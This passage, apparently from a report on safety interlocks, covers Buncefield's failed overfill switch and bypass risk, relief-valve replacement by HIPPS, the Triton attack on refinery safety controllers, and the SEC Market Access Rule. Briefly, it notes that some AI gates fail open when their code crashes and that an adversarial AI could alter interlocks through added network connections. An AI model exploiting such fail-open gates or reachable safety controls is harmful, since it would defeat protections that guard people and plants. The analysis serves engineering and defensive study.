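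No supervisor gave evidence at the civil trial, so Steel had to infer what happened in the control room, with help from an earlier incident. In August 2003 the gauge on Tank 903 stuck during a delivery, and the petrol rose about four metres without anyone noticing, until it passed the high-high alarm level. That time the independent switch worked and closed the valve. The same two supervisors were on duty then and in December 2005, and Steel concluded that they had simply been waiting for the alarms on both occasions.

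The switch worked in the 2003 incident, but the incident should also have been a warning, because demands on the switch were supposed to be rare. The site's incident report named inadequate procedures as a factor and went to head office, which did not respond. The supervisors still had no written instructions for filling a tank safely.

When staff rely on alarms, the interlock has to act more often. Suppose staff fill the imaginary tank 100 times a year and on 20 of those fillings wait for an alarm that depends on the gauge. If the gauge sticks on one filling in 50, the switch will have to act 0.4 times a year, four times as often as the team assumed. The tank will then overflow about once in 570 years instead of once in 2,280, even though the interlock is as reliable as before.

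The Buncefield site also depended more on the switches because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switches were often out of order. The Competent Authority criticised managers for failing to consider the two problems together.

The supervisors knew about some of the danger. They kept an alarm clock in the control room, partly to remind them that tanks were nearly full, and one supervisor asked for a back-up switch. Macleod (2025) argues in *Buncefield* that they distrusted the switches as well as the gauges. The request fits that reading, but the supervisor's stated reason was that the gauging system was becoming unreliable. People can also doubt a safeguard and still depend on it, especially when they are working up to 84 hours a week, as some of these supervisors were.

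### A narrow job and no coverage

The switch's job stayed the same throughout. It was there to prevent one tank from overfilling, and it could only sound an alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines. A work instruction at the depot stated that "Tank overfill is prevented by a roof mounted Cobham switch", though Cobham was not the switch's maker. In December 2005 the instruction still described a clear and modest job, but the switch could no longer sound the alarm or close the valves.

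This is a clear case of remit erosion. It went unnoticed because auditors checked only whether the depot had a safety management system, not whether staff used it. Technicians tested the switch with the lever, and nobody checked whether it would respond to petrol.

Meanwhile, the depot had become more dependent on the switch. Fuel throughput had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, partly because a neighbouring Shell terminal closed in 2002. Supervisors could not directly stop deliveries from two of the three pipelines. If the switch did not stop them, supervisors had to telephone another terminal or have someone use a manual call point on the site next door. Nobody had assigned the switch anything new, so this was not remit growth. A gate can become much more important without any change to its specification, and a company that reviews only the specification will miss this.

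### What a week's bypass costs

The lowered lever disabled the switch by accident, but plants also disable interlocks on purpose, usually to test or repair them, which is called a bypass. Unlike a broker's decision to release a single stopped order, a bypass leaves the plant without that protection until somebody removes the bypass.

Even a short bypass can outweigh all the random failures in the PFDavg calculation. Suppose the company bypasses its interlock for one week a year and keeps filling the tank as usual. The interlock is then certain to fail for 7/365 of the year, or about 0.019. For the rest of the year its PFDavg is still 4.4 × 10⁻³. The combined figure is:

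0.019 + (0.981 × 0.0044) ≈ 0.0235

The interlock's risk reduction factor drops from 228 to about 43, which moves it from the SIL 2 range to the SIL 1 range. The tank can now be expected to overflow about once in 430 years.

By the same calculation, the company can bypass the interlock for up to about 49 hours a year and stay in the SIL 2 range. To keep the risk reduction factor of 200 that it decided it needed, it can bypass the interlock for only about five and a half hours a year.

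The previous switch on Buncefield's Tank 912 was out of order for about 12 weeks in the spring of 2004. Even if it had worked perfectly for the rest of the year, its risk reduction factor for that year would have been only about 4.

### Permits, time limits and tests

A bypass permit is a written authorisation to disable a particular function for a stated reason and a limited time. It also lists the measures that will protect the plant in the meantime. The permit reduces the calculated risk by shortening the bypass and making a dangerous demand during it less likely.

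Good substitutes for a bypassed interlock are hard to find. If an operator watched the tank during the bypassed week and caught nine out of ten overfills, the overall risk reduction factor would recover to about 160, still below the target of 200. Stopping deliveries to the tank is more effective, because an overfill interlock is not needed while the tank is not filling. The American Petroleum Institute's guidance already required sites to stop deliveries when a level detector failed, until they had repaired it or put manual procedures in place.

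A time limit on overriding an interlock works only if someone adds up the hours it is overridden. In *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), the Process Safety Leadership Group, which brought together industry, trade unions and regulators after the accident, told companies to consider when an override is necessary, who may use it and for how long, and whether overrides in use would show up in their logs. It also told them to weigh the protection lost during an override against the danger of being unable to override an interlock in an emergency.

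A permit system would probably have exposed the long outages on Tanks 911 and 912, but it would not have helped with the lever in December 2005, because nobody knew the switch was disabled, so nobody would have applied for a permit. Accidental bypasses require a test that records how the equipment was found, exercises the function, and then confirms that everything is back in its working position. A design that cannot be left disabled is better still. After the accident, TAV added a pin that stopped the lever from going below horizontal.

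### The guidance after Buncefield

Process Engineering's *Buncefield board demands major safety changes* reported that the Investigation Board wanted all such tanks to have an automatic shutdown fully independent of the gauge. The board also wanted depots receiving fuel to have ultimate control over filling their tanks. The Process Safety Leadership Group was a little less strict about the shutdown. It set SIL 1 as the minimum and said protection should "preferably" be automatic and separate from the gauge. An existing site could use other measures if an automatic system would create more serious risks elsewhere and the site could show an equivalent result. The group also told companies to stop routine filling before the high alarm sounds.

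Germany's Commission for Plant Safety, which advises the federal government, went further and called for overfill protection that either has back-up equipment or monitors itself, Mark Hailwood explains in IChemE's bulletin. If the protection fails, staff should learn of it quickly and stop filling. Hailwood considers mechanical switches like the one at Buncefield effectively unacceptable under these criteria. Self-monitoring is a more direct remedy than frequent testing because it can cut the time a fault stays hidden from months to minutes.

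Most of these changes made the interlock better at preventing overfills, and the British guidance did not give it a new hazard to detect. The Investigation Board had asked sites to consider detecting petrol vapour around a tank and using the overfill protection system to respond. The Process Safety Leadership Group gave this a lower priority than preventing overflows, because detecting a spill can only limit the harm it does. The group also doubted that gas detectors would work reliably, since petrol vapour spreads in complicated ways. It suggested that companies consider liquid detectors connected to control-room alarms, which would leave the decision to people.

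There is little evidence on how well plants manage bypasses today. The closest recent case is the overfilled vapour recovery unit that HSE described in December 2023, but nobody had bypassed its protection. The case shows that, 18 years after Buncefield, at least one site handling petrol still lacked the independent overfill protection that the Investigation Board had called for.

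## High-integrity pressure protection: interlocks that replace relief valves

Companies have used interlocks called high-integrity pressure protection systems (HIPPS) to replace relief valves, which are themselves safety devices. This makes pressure protection a harder test than overfill protection of whether interlocks remain limited to their intended functions.

### Letting the pressure out or shutting it off

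In a typical relief valve, a spring holds a disc over an opening in a vessel. If the pressure inside rises above a set value, it pushes the disc away and some of the contents escape, often through pipes to a flare, which burns them. The valve needs no sensor, computer or electricity, because the pressure opens it.

A HIPPS keeps the contents in and cuts off the source of the pressure. Coakley, in *Is there a way to protect piping from overpressure events*, describes a layout in which three sensors measure the pressure and a logic solver closes two valves when at least two of the sensors read too high. The valves sit one behind the other, so either can stop the flow. They also have to close in time. The regulator HSE notes in *Safety instrumented systems for the overpressure protection of pipeline risers* that pressure in a pipeline often takes hours to build up, but a pipeline full of liquid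 may need much faster valves. Closing them too abruptly can send a damaging pressure surge through the liquid.

A large enough relief valve works whatever made the pressure rise, but a HIPPS works only against the sources it can cut off. If it stops the feed to a vessel while a fire heats the vessel from outside, the pressure will keep rising. Companies therefore use a HIPPS in two ways, as Henry explains in *Vessel Overpressure Protection Using System Design*. It can handle some causes of overpressure, leaving a smaller relief valve to handle the rest, or it can handle all of them, so that the vessel needs no relief valve.

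### How the codes came to allow it

Companies were replacing relief valves with instruments before any code specified how to do it. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which writes the main US code for pressure vessels, and the American Petroleum Institute (API) saw that companies were doing this inconsistently, according to Inspectioneering's *ASME Pressure Vessels Without PRDs* (2023). They agreed on minimum requirements, which ASME published in 1996 as Code Case 2211.

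Under the 1996 rule, pressure could never exceed the vessel's maximum allowable working pressure. The Welding Research Council's guide to the rule, *Guidance on the Application of Code Case 2211* (2005), recommended allowing a small excess, similar to what the code allowed with a relief valve. When ASME moved the rule into the main code in 2008, it set the limit for instrumented protection at 116% of the maximum allowable working pressure, corrected for temperature. Most of these provisions are now in the code's Section XIII.

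The code makes the company that uses the vessel, not the manufacturer or design contractor, responsible for the decision. A team that includes operations staff must identify every credible cause of overpressure and assess the reliability of the instruments. The person in charge of operating the vessel must sign the results, and local authorities may also have to approve them. With a few exceptions, vessels that hold only steam, air or hot water cannot use instruments in place of relief valves.

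API 521, API's guidance on relief systems, also recommends high-integrity systems only where relief devices are impractical. ICEweb's *Using Instrumented Systems for Overpressure Protection* explains that the fourth edition set this condition, though it let designers take credit for some instruments when sizing a flare. The current edition, API's *Pressure-Relieving And Depressuring Systems* (2020), keeps the condition. For companies without their own risk criteria, API recommends at least SIL 3 performance overall, according to slides published by TAPPI, the paper industry's technical association.

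"Impractical" can be read broadly. Henry's examples of cases that may qualify include runaway chemical reactions and fluids that would plug a relief valve, but also reducing the number or size of relief vents, which almost any plant could find useful. Henry still thinks companies should replace relief valves only rarely, and warns against doing so where a relief valve is the practical solution.

The practice has still spread. In *Choosing HIPS over PRV*, Summers (2018) recalls that the term "high integrity protective system" once applied to a few very specific uses. By 2018 it seemed to cover any safety instrumented system that reduced the need for relief valves, and Summers thought the trend was unlikely to stop. The oil and gas producers' association IOGP called such systems "increasingly common" in *High Integrity Protection Systems* (2021). Neither source counts installations, so the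 size of the increase is unclear.

### Smaller flares and thinner pipes

Designers size a flare for the worst case, in which one event makes many vessels vent at once. Suppose a loss of cooling water would make 30 vessels each release 20 tonnes of vapour an hour. The flare would then need a capacity of 600 tonnes an hour. If HIPPS cut off the heating to 20 of the vessels, the flare would need only 200 tonnes an hour, plus some allowance for any HIPPS that failed to act.

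A high-integrity pressure protection system (HIPPS) is especially attractive when a company wants to expand an old plant. Marszal and Mitchell's *Justifying the Use of High Integrity Pressure Protection Systems (HIPPS)* describes the capacity of existing relief systems as a significant constraint on expansion at refineries and chemical plants. A HIPPS may let such a plant grow without a larger flare. E2G's *Applying High Integrity Pressure Protection Systems (HIPPS) in Petrochemical Plants* notes that it also reduces emissions from flaring.

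On pipelines from oil and gas wells, a HIPPS offers a different saving. If a valve at the far end closes, the pressure in the pipe can climb towards the full pressure of the well. A pipe strong enough for that needs more steel along its whole length, and HSE accepts that on a long pipeline the cost can make a project uneconomic. With a HIPPS near the well, the company can install a weaker pipe.

HSE does not accept that high pressure alone justifies a HIPPS. It cites the Gyrfalcon field in the Gulf of Mexico, which started production in 1999 from a reservoir at 14,752 pounds per square inch and used pipe strong enough not to need one. But the well was only 2.9 miles from the platform, so the example is of little use for judging the cost of a fifty-mile pipeline.

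Coakley, an engineer at Saudi Aramco, presents HIPPS as a way to cut capital costs, whereas Henry expects instruments to cost more than ordinary relief valves. Both can be right, because a relief valve is cheap and a HIPPS saves money mainly when it avoids a large flare or a long stretch of thick pipe.

### One overpressure in 10,000 years

Suppose a vessel has a HIPPS and no relief valve. Something pushes the pressure too high once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year, and the HIPPS has a PFDavg of 10⁻³, on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. The expected frequency of overpressure that nothing stops is:

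0.1 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴ a year

That is one event in about 10,000 years, or a chance of about 0.3% over 30 years of operation. It is also the threshold at which an overpressure stopped counting as credible under WRC's guide. Henry notes that a company may want no more than one event in 100,000 years if the result would be catastrophic. This HIPPS would miss that target by a factor of ten.

If demands come once a year instead, the same equipment lets through one overpressure in about 1,000 years. Demands can become more frequent for reasons unrelated to the HIPPS. HSE mentions hydrates (ice-like solids that block pipes) and the closing of other safety valves downstream. A spurious trip of one interlock can therefore place a demand on another.

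A fault that affects both valves also changes the result. Suppose, for simplicity, that the sensors and logic solver never fail and that each valve has a hidden dangerous failure once in about 33 years. With yearly tests, λT is 0.03. If 5% of these failures disable both valves, the formula for two channels gives:

0.05 × 0.03/2 + (0.95 × 0.03)²/3 ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻³

This matches the PFDavg in the example, and 5% was the share that a Norwegian industry handbook gave for shutdown valves in 2013. It was probably too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They found 279 hidden dangerous failures among 1,120 shutdown valves, 68 of them involving a shared cause, and suggested a share of 12%. With that figure:

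0.12 × 0.03/2 + (0.88 × 0.03)²/3 ≈ 2.0 × 10⁻³

The HIPPS now lets through one overpressure in about 4,900 years, or one in about 490 years if demands are also ten times as frequent. The share varied greatly between installations, and some sites had no shared failures for certain types of equipment, so 12% is a better starting point than 5% but not a prediction for any one plant. Relief valves can also have shared failures, and Hauge and colleagues suggested 11% for them.

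A fault that both creates the demand and disables the HIPPS would raise the risk more. An ordinary shutdown system usually acts before the HIPPS, and HSE warns that because the two use the same technology, they will always share some causes of failure. Suppose every demand on the HIPPS follows a failure of the ordinary system, and in one case in 100 the same cause has also disabled the HIPPS. The chance that the HIPPS fails on a demand then rises to 0.01 + (0.99 × 0.001), or about 0.011. Overpressure gets through about once in 910 years, even though every component is as reliable as before.

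### What the plant loses with the relief valve

The case for HIPPS is that it can protect against process upsets at least as well as a relief valve, while also preventing a release that the valve would cause. Summers accepts this but stresses that achieving the same protection in a working plant takes much more than good design. A HIPPS is more complex than a relief valve, and each of its parts has to act when a demand occurs.

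Designers can make some failures safe. HSE recommends valves that a spring closes when electrical or hydraulic power fails, so that a power cut stops production instead of removing the protection. But it warns that some undersea control valves stay in their last position when they lose power. A spring may also fail to close a valve that hydrates have jammed open.

Testing is harder than for an overfill switch, especially on the seabed. Technicians can move a valve part of the way without stopping production, but HSE estimates that this test finds only about half the possible faults. It cannot show whether the valve closes fully, how fast it closes or whether it leaks. Suppose a company runs this partial test every year on a valve from the example and closes the valve fully only every five years. The valve's own PFDavg is then 0.0075 from the faults the yearly test finds plus 0.0375 from the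 others. The total of 0.045 is three times the figure for a full test every year. More tests would help, but the extra helicopter flights and undersea work would also put people at risk.

These costs continue for as long as the plant relies on the HIPPS, whereas the company saves on steel or flare capacity at the start. Later managers have to pay for the tests without getting the saving, which gives them a reason to delay or skip them. Some pipelines come to depend less on the HIPPS because the pressure in the well may eventually drop below what the pipe can withstand, although corrosion may weaken the pipe in the meantime.

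The relief valve also provides a backup that works differently from the instruments. Suppose a full-size relief valve fails on one demand in 100. If the company in the example kept one behind its HIPPS, and the two failed independently, overpressure would get past both about once in a million years. Without the relief valve, the only backup to the HIPPS is the strength of the steel.

HSE bases its advice for offshore pipelines on that strength. Its main concern is the riser, the section of pipe that climbs from the seabed to a platform where people work. Its first choice is a pipe that can withstand the full source pressure, and its second is a full-size relief valve combined with an ordinary shutdown system. Designs that rely on a HIPPS rank lower, according to what would happen to the riser if the HIPPS failed. The best of these risers should survive undamaged, the next have less than about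 a 5% chance of leaking or bursting, and the worst would probably burst. HSE tells inspectors to resist the worst design strongly, because it does not want companies to rely on instruments alone to prevent a catastrophe when they could reasonably do something else, such as redesign the pipeline.

### More reliance without more authority

HSE distinguishes between safety functions that act early, with other protection behind them, those that act last, and the few that are the only protection. When a company removes a relief valve, the interlock has less protection behind it, or none. It still measures pressure and closes valves, as pressure trips did before, but its failure now matters much more.

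Plants rely more on interlocks now that interlocks have taken over work from relief valves, but this has not given an individual HIPPS general authority over the plant. A gate gains authority when it is allowed to make more kinds of decisions. A HIPPS that could slow production to save energy, or decide which unit of a refinery to sacrifice, would have more authority than a pressure trip.

HSE advises that the valves should serve only the HIPPS and that the basic function should run by itself, preferably on logic that nobody can reprogram and with no means of inhibiting it. Other installations may read the system's pressures and valve positions, and engineers may add conveniences such as a remote reset, provided that these cannot interfere with the basic function. HSE considers any design that needs more than SIL 3 questionable, because nobody can assure such reliability in practice.

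The Buncefield depot came to depend more on its switches without anyone deciding that it should, whereas someone has to decide to rely on a HIPPS and sign for that decision. Under the ASME code, that person works for the company that saves money by using the HIPPS, though local authorities may require their own approval. Britain's offshore regime is stricter. The company must justify the HIPPS in a safety case that HSE assesses, and show that none of the safer options is reasonably practicable.

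Approving each HIPPS separately can miss a risk they create together. In the flare example, 20 HIPPS with a PFDavg of 10⁻³ would all have to act when the cooling water failed. If they failed independently, there would be about a 2% chance that at least one did not act, and about a one in 5,300 chance that two or more did not. But if a technician had set all the sensors too high, the flare could receive the full 600 tonnes an hour, well above its capacity of 220, even though a flare with room for one failure might have looked adequate under the assumption of independence.

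## Triton 2017: an attack on safety controllers

The interlock failures described so far were accidents. In 2017, intruders deliberately changed the software of safety controllers at an oil refinery in Saudi Arabia. Investigators named the malware Triton after the Triconex controllers it targeted. The French company Schneider Electric sells these controllers, which serve as the logic solvers of safety instrumented systems.

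US officials have not named the refinery, but E&E News identified it in 2019 as part of Petro Rabigh, a large complex on the Red Sea in which the state oil company Saudi Aramco had a 37.5% stake. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) draws on published reports and gives the fullest public timeline.

### Two unexplained shutdowns

The intruders were in the company's office network by May 2017. They did not have to be at the refinery to reach and change its safety controllers. On 2 June, one controller shut down and halted production. Schneider Electric's specialists tested it on site and took it to their laboratory, but found nothing very unusual. The engineers blamed a mechanical fault, and the refinery restarted after a week.

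That mistake was easy to make, because spurious trips happen and engineers respond by looking for a faulty part. But the wrong diagnosis gave the intruders two more months.

At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, six controllers began a safety shutdown, although control-room staff could see nothing wrong on their screens or in the plant. Each controller has several processors that check one another, and Idaho National Laboratory reports that the processors' code no longer matched. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the mismatch to bugs in the malware.

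The refinery was lucky that the malware had bugs, but it also benefited from controllers designed to shut down the process when they detected a fault in themselves. The AI gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* instead let an action through when their own code crashes. If the controllers had worked that way, the refinery would have kept running and nobody would have had a reason to look for malware.

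A team from Saudi Aramco investigated the second shutdown and at first could not rule out an insider. It found the Triton files along with much other malware. The American security firm FireEye then took over removing the intruders, who fought to keep their access. *TRISIS Malware* (2017) reports that Dragos, another security firm, found the malware independently in mid-November. Both firms published their first analyses in December.

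The second shutdown lasted ten days. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000, which seems far too low for the complete shutdown it describes. Petro Rabigh had sales of more than $9 billion a year, or about $250 million every ten days. E&E News reported that only part of the complex went offline, which might explain some of the difference.

Each controller had a key switch, and the intruders could overwrite only controllers whose switches were in the "program" position. Keeping the switches out of that position would have prevented the attack from working as it did. Schneider Electric instructed users never to leave a controller in "program", and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) repeated this instruction in an alert. Leaving the switches there is an example of remit erosion, like the missing padlock at Buncefield.

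### What the intruders could have caused

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, quoting a US government analysis, noted that disabling a safety controller does no physical harm by itself. Serious harm would also require an ordinary fault or an attack on the control system.

The intruders may have been able to cause the second event too, because investigators believed they had also breached the refinery's control system. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that the controllers protected equipment for managing burners and recovering sulphur. Julian Gutmanis, who reportedly led the Aramco team, said the worst case was an explosion or a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.

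The intruders' intent is less certain. The indictment alleges that they wanted to be able to damage the refinery, and that they designed Triton to make the safety systems unsafe while those systems appeared to work normally. *Cyber Attack Highlights Risks to Industrial Control Systems* quotes FireEye's first assessment, made with "moderate confidence", that the intruders were developing the ability to cause physical damage and had shut down the plant by mistake. Sources told E&E News that the intruders meant to keep their access and wait. These accounts agree that the shutdowns were not the goal, but they do not establish whether anyone had decided to cause an explosion.

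### Charges and sanctions

Suspicion fell first on Iran, partly because a group linked to its government had probed the company's networks. In October 2018, FireEye publicly linked the attack to TsNIIKhM, a Russian state research institute in Moscow. The US Treasury sanctioned the institute on 23 October 2020 (Willkie, *OFAC designates Russian institution responsible for Triton malware cyberattacks*, 2020).

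In June 2021, a US grand jury indicted Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* announced the charges in March 2022. Gladkikh faces one count each of conspiracy to damage an energy facility, attempting to damage an energy facility, and conspiracy to commit computer fraud. The State Department offered up to $10 million for information. An indictment is an allegation, so Gladkikh's role remains unproven.

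According to the US Department of Justice, the group also tried and failed to break into a US company with similar refineries between February and July 2018. In *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping*, Miller, Brubaker and colleagues confirmed that FireEye was responding to an intrusion by the same group at another facility.

### Why the failure formula leaves out an attacker

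The imaginary petrol tank shows how much an attacker changes the calculation. Its interlock faces a demand once in ten years and has a PFDavg of 4.4 × 10⁻³, so random failures cause 0.00044 overflows a year. Now suppose there is one chance in 1,000 each year that an attacker disables the interlock and then overfills the tank. The total is:

0.00044 + 0.001 = 0.00144 a year

The tank now overflows about once in 700 years, although the company's limit was once in 2,000 years. PFDavg has not changed, because it excludes deliberately caused failures.

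The usual remedies do little against such an attack. A second channel would cut random overflows to about 0.00002 a year, but total overflows would fall only to about 0.00102. If both channels run the same program, an attacker who can change one can probably change the other. More frequent proof tests would also help little against malware that lets the interlock respond normally until the attack begins.

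The company could add the chance of an attack to its calculation, but to meet its target with one channel, it would have to show that successful attacks happen less than once in about 16,000 years. No plant has records that could support such a figure, and the rate depends on attackers' goals and abilities, which may change within months. The IET's *Code of Practice* on cyber security and safety lists this contrast between changing threats and static safety analysis among the difficulties of combining the two fields.

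An attacker can also defeat several protection layers at once if the control system, its alarms and the interlock are all reachable from the same network.

### Sharing a network or a logic solver

How easily an intruder can get from one layer to another depends partly on how the company connects them. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) compares several designs, which fall into three groups:

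| Design | What the control and safety systems share | How common in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Nothing, or a simple data link | The usual design for older systems |
| Integrated | A network and sometimes an engineering workstation | Increasingly common |
| Combined | A logic solver | Still few |

The association gives no counts. Ayala (2023), in *Protecting Integrated Control and Safety Systems Against Cyber Threats*, describes a slow move towards integration over 30 years.

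In an integrated design, the control and safety systems have separate logic solvers, so staff can see which equipment belongs to the safety system and lock it away. But people can change both systems from one shared workstation. In a combined design, control and safety programs may run on the same processor, which makes their independence harder to demonstrate. Engineers also change control programs much more often than safety programs, so with a shared logic solver they frequently make changes on the device that runs the safety program. The 61508 Association concludes that cyber security risks increase with integration, although suppliers can get all these designs certified to IEC 61508.

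*Integrated but separate*, an article Prew wrote around 2007 for the equipment maker ABB, sets out the case for integration. A company needs only one set of engineering tools, spare parts and training courses, and a combined system can share expensive sensors and wiring. Engineers can also move a function from one system to the other late in a project without redesigning the equipment. Staff get better data on valve condition and on how often the interlock trips. The trip data could improve safety by showing when demands on the interlock come more often than the company assumed.

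Prew argues that software can keep the control and safety systems apart even inside one controller. In ABB's combined system, the two programs use separate parts of the memory, operators' screens can normally only read safety data, and someone must enable any override by hand at the controller. Prew therefore counts each layer's risk reduction as fully as if the layers ran on separate equipment. In one example, a control function reduces risk by a factor of 10 and a safety function by a factor of 1,000, so together they would reduce it by a factor of 10,000.

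That total depends heavily on the control and safety functions failing independently. If one failure in 100 of the control function also disabled the safety function, as in the similar HIPPS example, the combined factor would be only about 910. Prew argues that the shared controller's greater reliability outweighs the added risk of common failures. That may be true of hardware faults, but the argument does not address intruders.

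More recent articles do address intruders. Control Engineering's *Integrated control system can reduce cybersecurity risk* argues that an integrated system provides enough logical separation while leaving less equipment to secure. Emerson's *Sustainable cybersecurity architecture for safety instrumented systems* says that separate, interfaced and integrated systems can all be well protected if the company defines the protection beforehand and enforces it. ABB and Emerson both sell such systems, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the argument has some merit because a company with one well-maintained set of defences may be safer than one with two neglected sets.

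Triton gives some support to both sides. Petro Rabigh's safety controllers were separate devices from its control system, but this did not protect them, because the attackers could still reach them. But Triton also altered the controllers' software. Logical separation inside a combined controller is partly software too, so an intruder with that much access might be able to remove it. Logical separation can probably protect against ordinary faults, but having no path for commands is safer against a capable intruder.

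A company can isolate its safety system and still get most of the data from it. The FBI recommends an isolated network for the controllers and their workstations, and a one-way gateway that lets data out of the safety system but nothing in. The company would lose the savings from shared equipment, and staff would have to carry in software updates on drives scanned for malware.

### Using the safety and security standards together

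IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, requires companies to group equipment with similar security needs into zones and control every connection, or conduit, between them. An integrated safety system can have its own zone behind a firewall, but a combined one has to share a zone with the control system.

Safety and security standards can conflict. Security staff want to fix a weakness quickly, but safety rules require a review before anyone changes an interlock. The review helps prevent careless changes, but it can also delay repairs that would keep intruders out. Schneider Electric released a corrected version of the affected controller in June 2018, ten months after the second shutdown, and the FBI warned in March 2022 that vulnerable older versions were still in use.

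IEC (2019) published a technical report, TR 63069, that offers only guidance on applying IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. A successor in preparation would also set requirements, according to *Framework for safety and security*, a project that the German standards body DIN began in April 2025.

Regulators had started to act before Triton became public. Britain's HSE issued OG86, its guidance on the cyber security of industrial control systems, in March 2017. Purewal's *Cyber Security*, a presentation for HSE, called the second edition of IEC 61511 the regulator's benchmark because that edition has specific security requirements. But most rules on the security of safety systems came after the attack, as ISA's *The impact of safety instrumented system isolation* points out. Lane's *Transitioning from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (2026) says OG86 established only essential protections, and urges operators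 of British major-hazard sites to go further and treat cyber risk as a major accident hazard.

### The same job with more ways in

The important factor in Triton was how many people could reach the controllers, whose remit had not grown. Butcher (2019), in a presentation for HSE, attributes the growing threat across industry to wider use of off-the-shelf technology, more connections for operation and maintenance, and changes in the attackers.

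A company can increase this exposure without changing the interlock's specification. If it connects the tank's logic solver to the office network to collect maintenance data, the interlock will still close the same valve at the same level, but people without access to the control room may now be able to change that level or stop the valve from closing. A review of the interlock's functions would not detect this, so the company also has to review every connection through which someone, or an adversarial AI system, could change the interlock.

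## The SEC Market Access Rule: what brokers must block

Only registered brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, so a hedge fund has to trade there through one. The broker lets the fund use its market participant identifier, a code that marks each order as the broker's. The broker is legally responsible for everything the fund does under that code.

By 2009 many of these orders reached the market without any broker checking them. Under direct market access, customers' orders passed through the broker's computers on the way to the exchange, while under sponsored access they bypassed those computers. Some brokers offering sponsored access applied no checks before the orders arrived, a practice traders called "naked" access. The SEC worried that such a broker might not know what its customers were doing in its name. Some brokers accepted a customer's assurance that it had its own checks.

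Customers liked sponsored access because it was fast, and some trading systems already measured response times in fractions of a millisecond. It also helped them keep their strategies secret and reduce their fees, because several customers could pool their orders under one member's code to get the discounts that exchanges gave high-volume members. Aite Group, a research firm, estimated that naked access made up 38% of daily trading in US shares, while Lime Brokerage, a broker that supported regulation, cited estimates from 10% to 38%.

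On 3 November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule. It ended naked access by requiring brokers to check orders automatically before they enter a market. The rule covers orders sent to exchanges and to alternative trading systems, which match buyers with sellers but are not registered as exchanges.

### Why a warning was not enough

In its January 2010 proposal, the SEC (2010) listed several expensive mistakes. In December 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen but offered 610,000 shares at one yen each. The exchange's rules did not let Mizuho cancel the resulting trade. In September 2008 a stream of erroneous orders from one firm drove Google's shares down 93% at one point, and Nasdaq had to cancel many trades and correct the closing price.

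In September 2009, Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after a smaller broker that traded through it had far exceeded its credit limits. The exchange sent Southwest alerts during the day, but like a tank alarm that relies on staff to close the valve, the alerts could not stop the trading themselves. The firm could not respond in time, and the trading continued until the day ended.

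People would have even less time to stop the faulty program in the SEC's example, which sends $720 million of orders in two minutes. At 1,000 orders a second, that is 120,000 orders of $6,000 each. A limit on the value of single orders, such as the $5 million maximum imagined earlier for Matrix Executions, would let them all through. To stop the program, a broker needs a check that adds orders together or detects repeated ones.

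On 6 May 2010, while the SEC was considering its proposal, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and soon recovered. The SEC cited this episode as evidence of how fast prices can move and feared that one firm's error could cause a similar fall.

Exchanges and industry regulators already had guidance on market access, but much of it was advisory. Nasdaq's new rule was binding but covered only trading on Nasdaq. Some brokers refused to offer naked access because they thought it too risky, and the SEC was also concerned that without a market-wide rule, they might have to offer it anyway to keep their customers.

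### An order on its way to the exchange

Suppose a hedge fund has a $1 million credit limit with its broker and sends an order to buy 1,000 shares at $50. The rule does not require a particular sequence of checks, but the broker's computer might run them as follows.

The pre-trade check first confirms that the order comes from someone the broker has approved. The SEC expects brokers to vet these people, verify their identity and keep the trading systems physically secure.

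The computer then checks whether the fund may trade this security. If the broker is not qualified to trade options, for example, it has to block every options order. If the broker is required to stop a customer from trading a particular share, it has to block that customer's orders for it.

The computer must also check trading rules that have to be met before an order enters the market. If the exchange has halted trading in the share, the broker must not send the order. If the fund were selling borrowed shares (a short sale), the order would need the correct label, and someone would normally have to confirm beforehand that there were shares to borrow. These checks usually have a definite yes-or-no answer.

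Mistakes are harder to recognise. The rule requires brokers to reject orders that exceed "appropriate price or size parameters". Suppose the share trades at about $50 and the broker rejects any price more than 10% away from that. If the fund types $500, the computer stops the order.

This price check catches errors that a limit on total value would miss. The SEC gives the example of a trader who wants 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000. Mizuho's intended and mistaken orders were also worth the same amount, 610,000 yen. A limit on the number of shares might have stopped Mizuho's order, but it would not stop the trader's order for 2 shares. A price check can catch both errors because both prices were absurd.

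However, an unusual price can be deliberate. An American Bar Association committee (2010) pointed out in a letter that firms often agree to make large trades at an average price for the day, which may be outside the best prices currently on offer.

The broker must also check for duplicate orders. If the fund sends the same order twice in quick succession, its program may be stuck in a loop, or the fund may be buying a large holding in small pieces. SIFMA (2010), a trade association for securities firms, banks and asset managers, warned that many clients typically trade in small sizes and that some reuse order numbers within a day. A broker that rejects a genuine order as a duplicate might make the client miss a good price.

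The SEC kept the requirement to check for duplicate orders but let brokers adapt it to how each customer trades. It expected the check to allow more repetition from a high-frequency trader than from individual investors. That is reasonable, but it makes the check loosest for the customers whose programs can send the most unwanted orders in a second.

Finally, the computer checks the fund's total orders against its credit limit. Suppose its orders so far come to $920,000. The new order brings the total to $970,000, so it passes. Another order of the same size would bring the total to $1,020,000, so the computer would have to reject it. A broker that trades with its own money needs a similar limit, which the rule calls a capital threshold. In the SEC's example of the faulty program, a $1 million limit would stop the 167th order, after about a sixth of a second.

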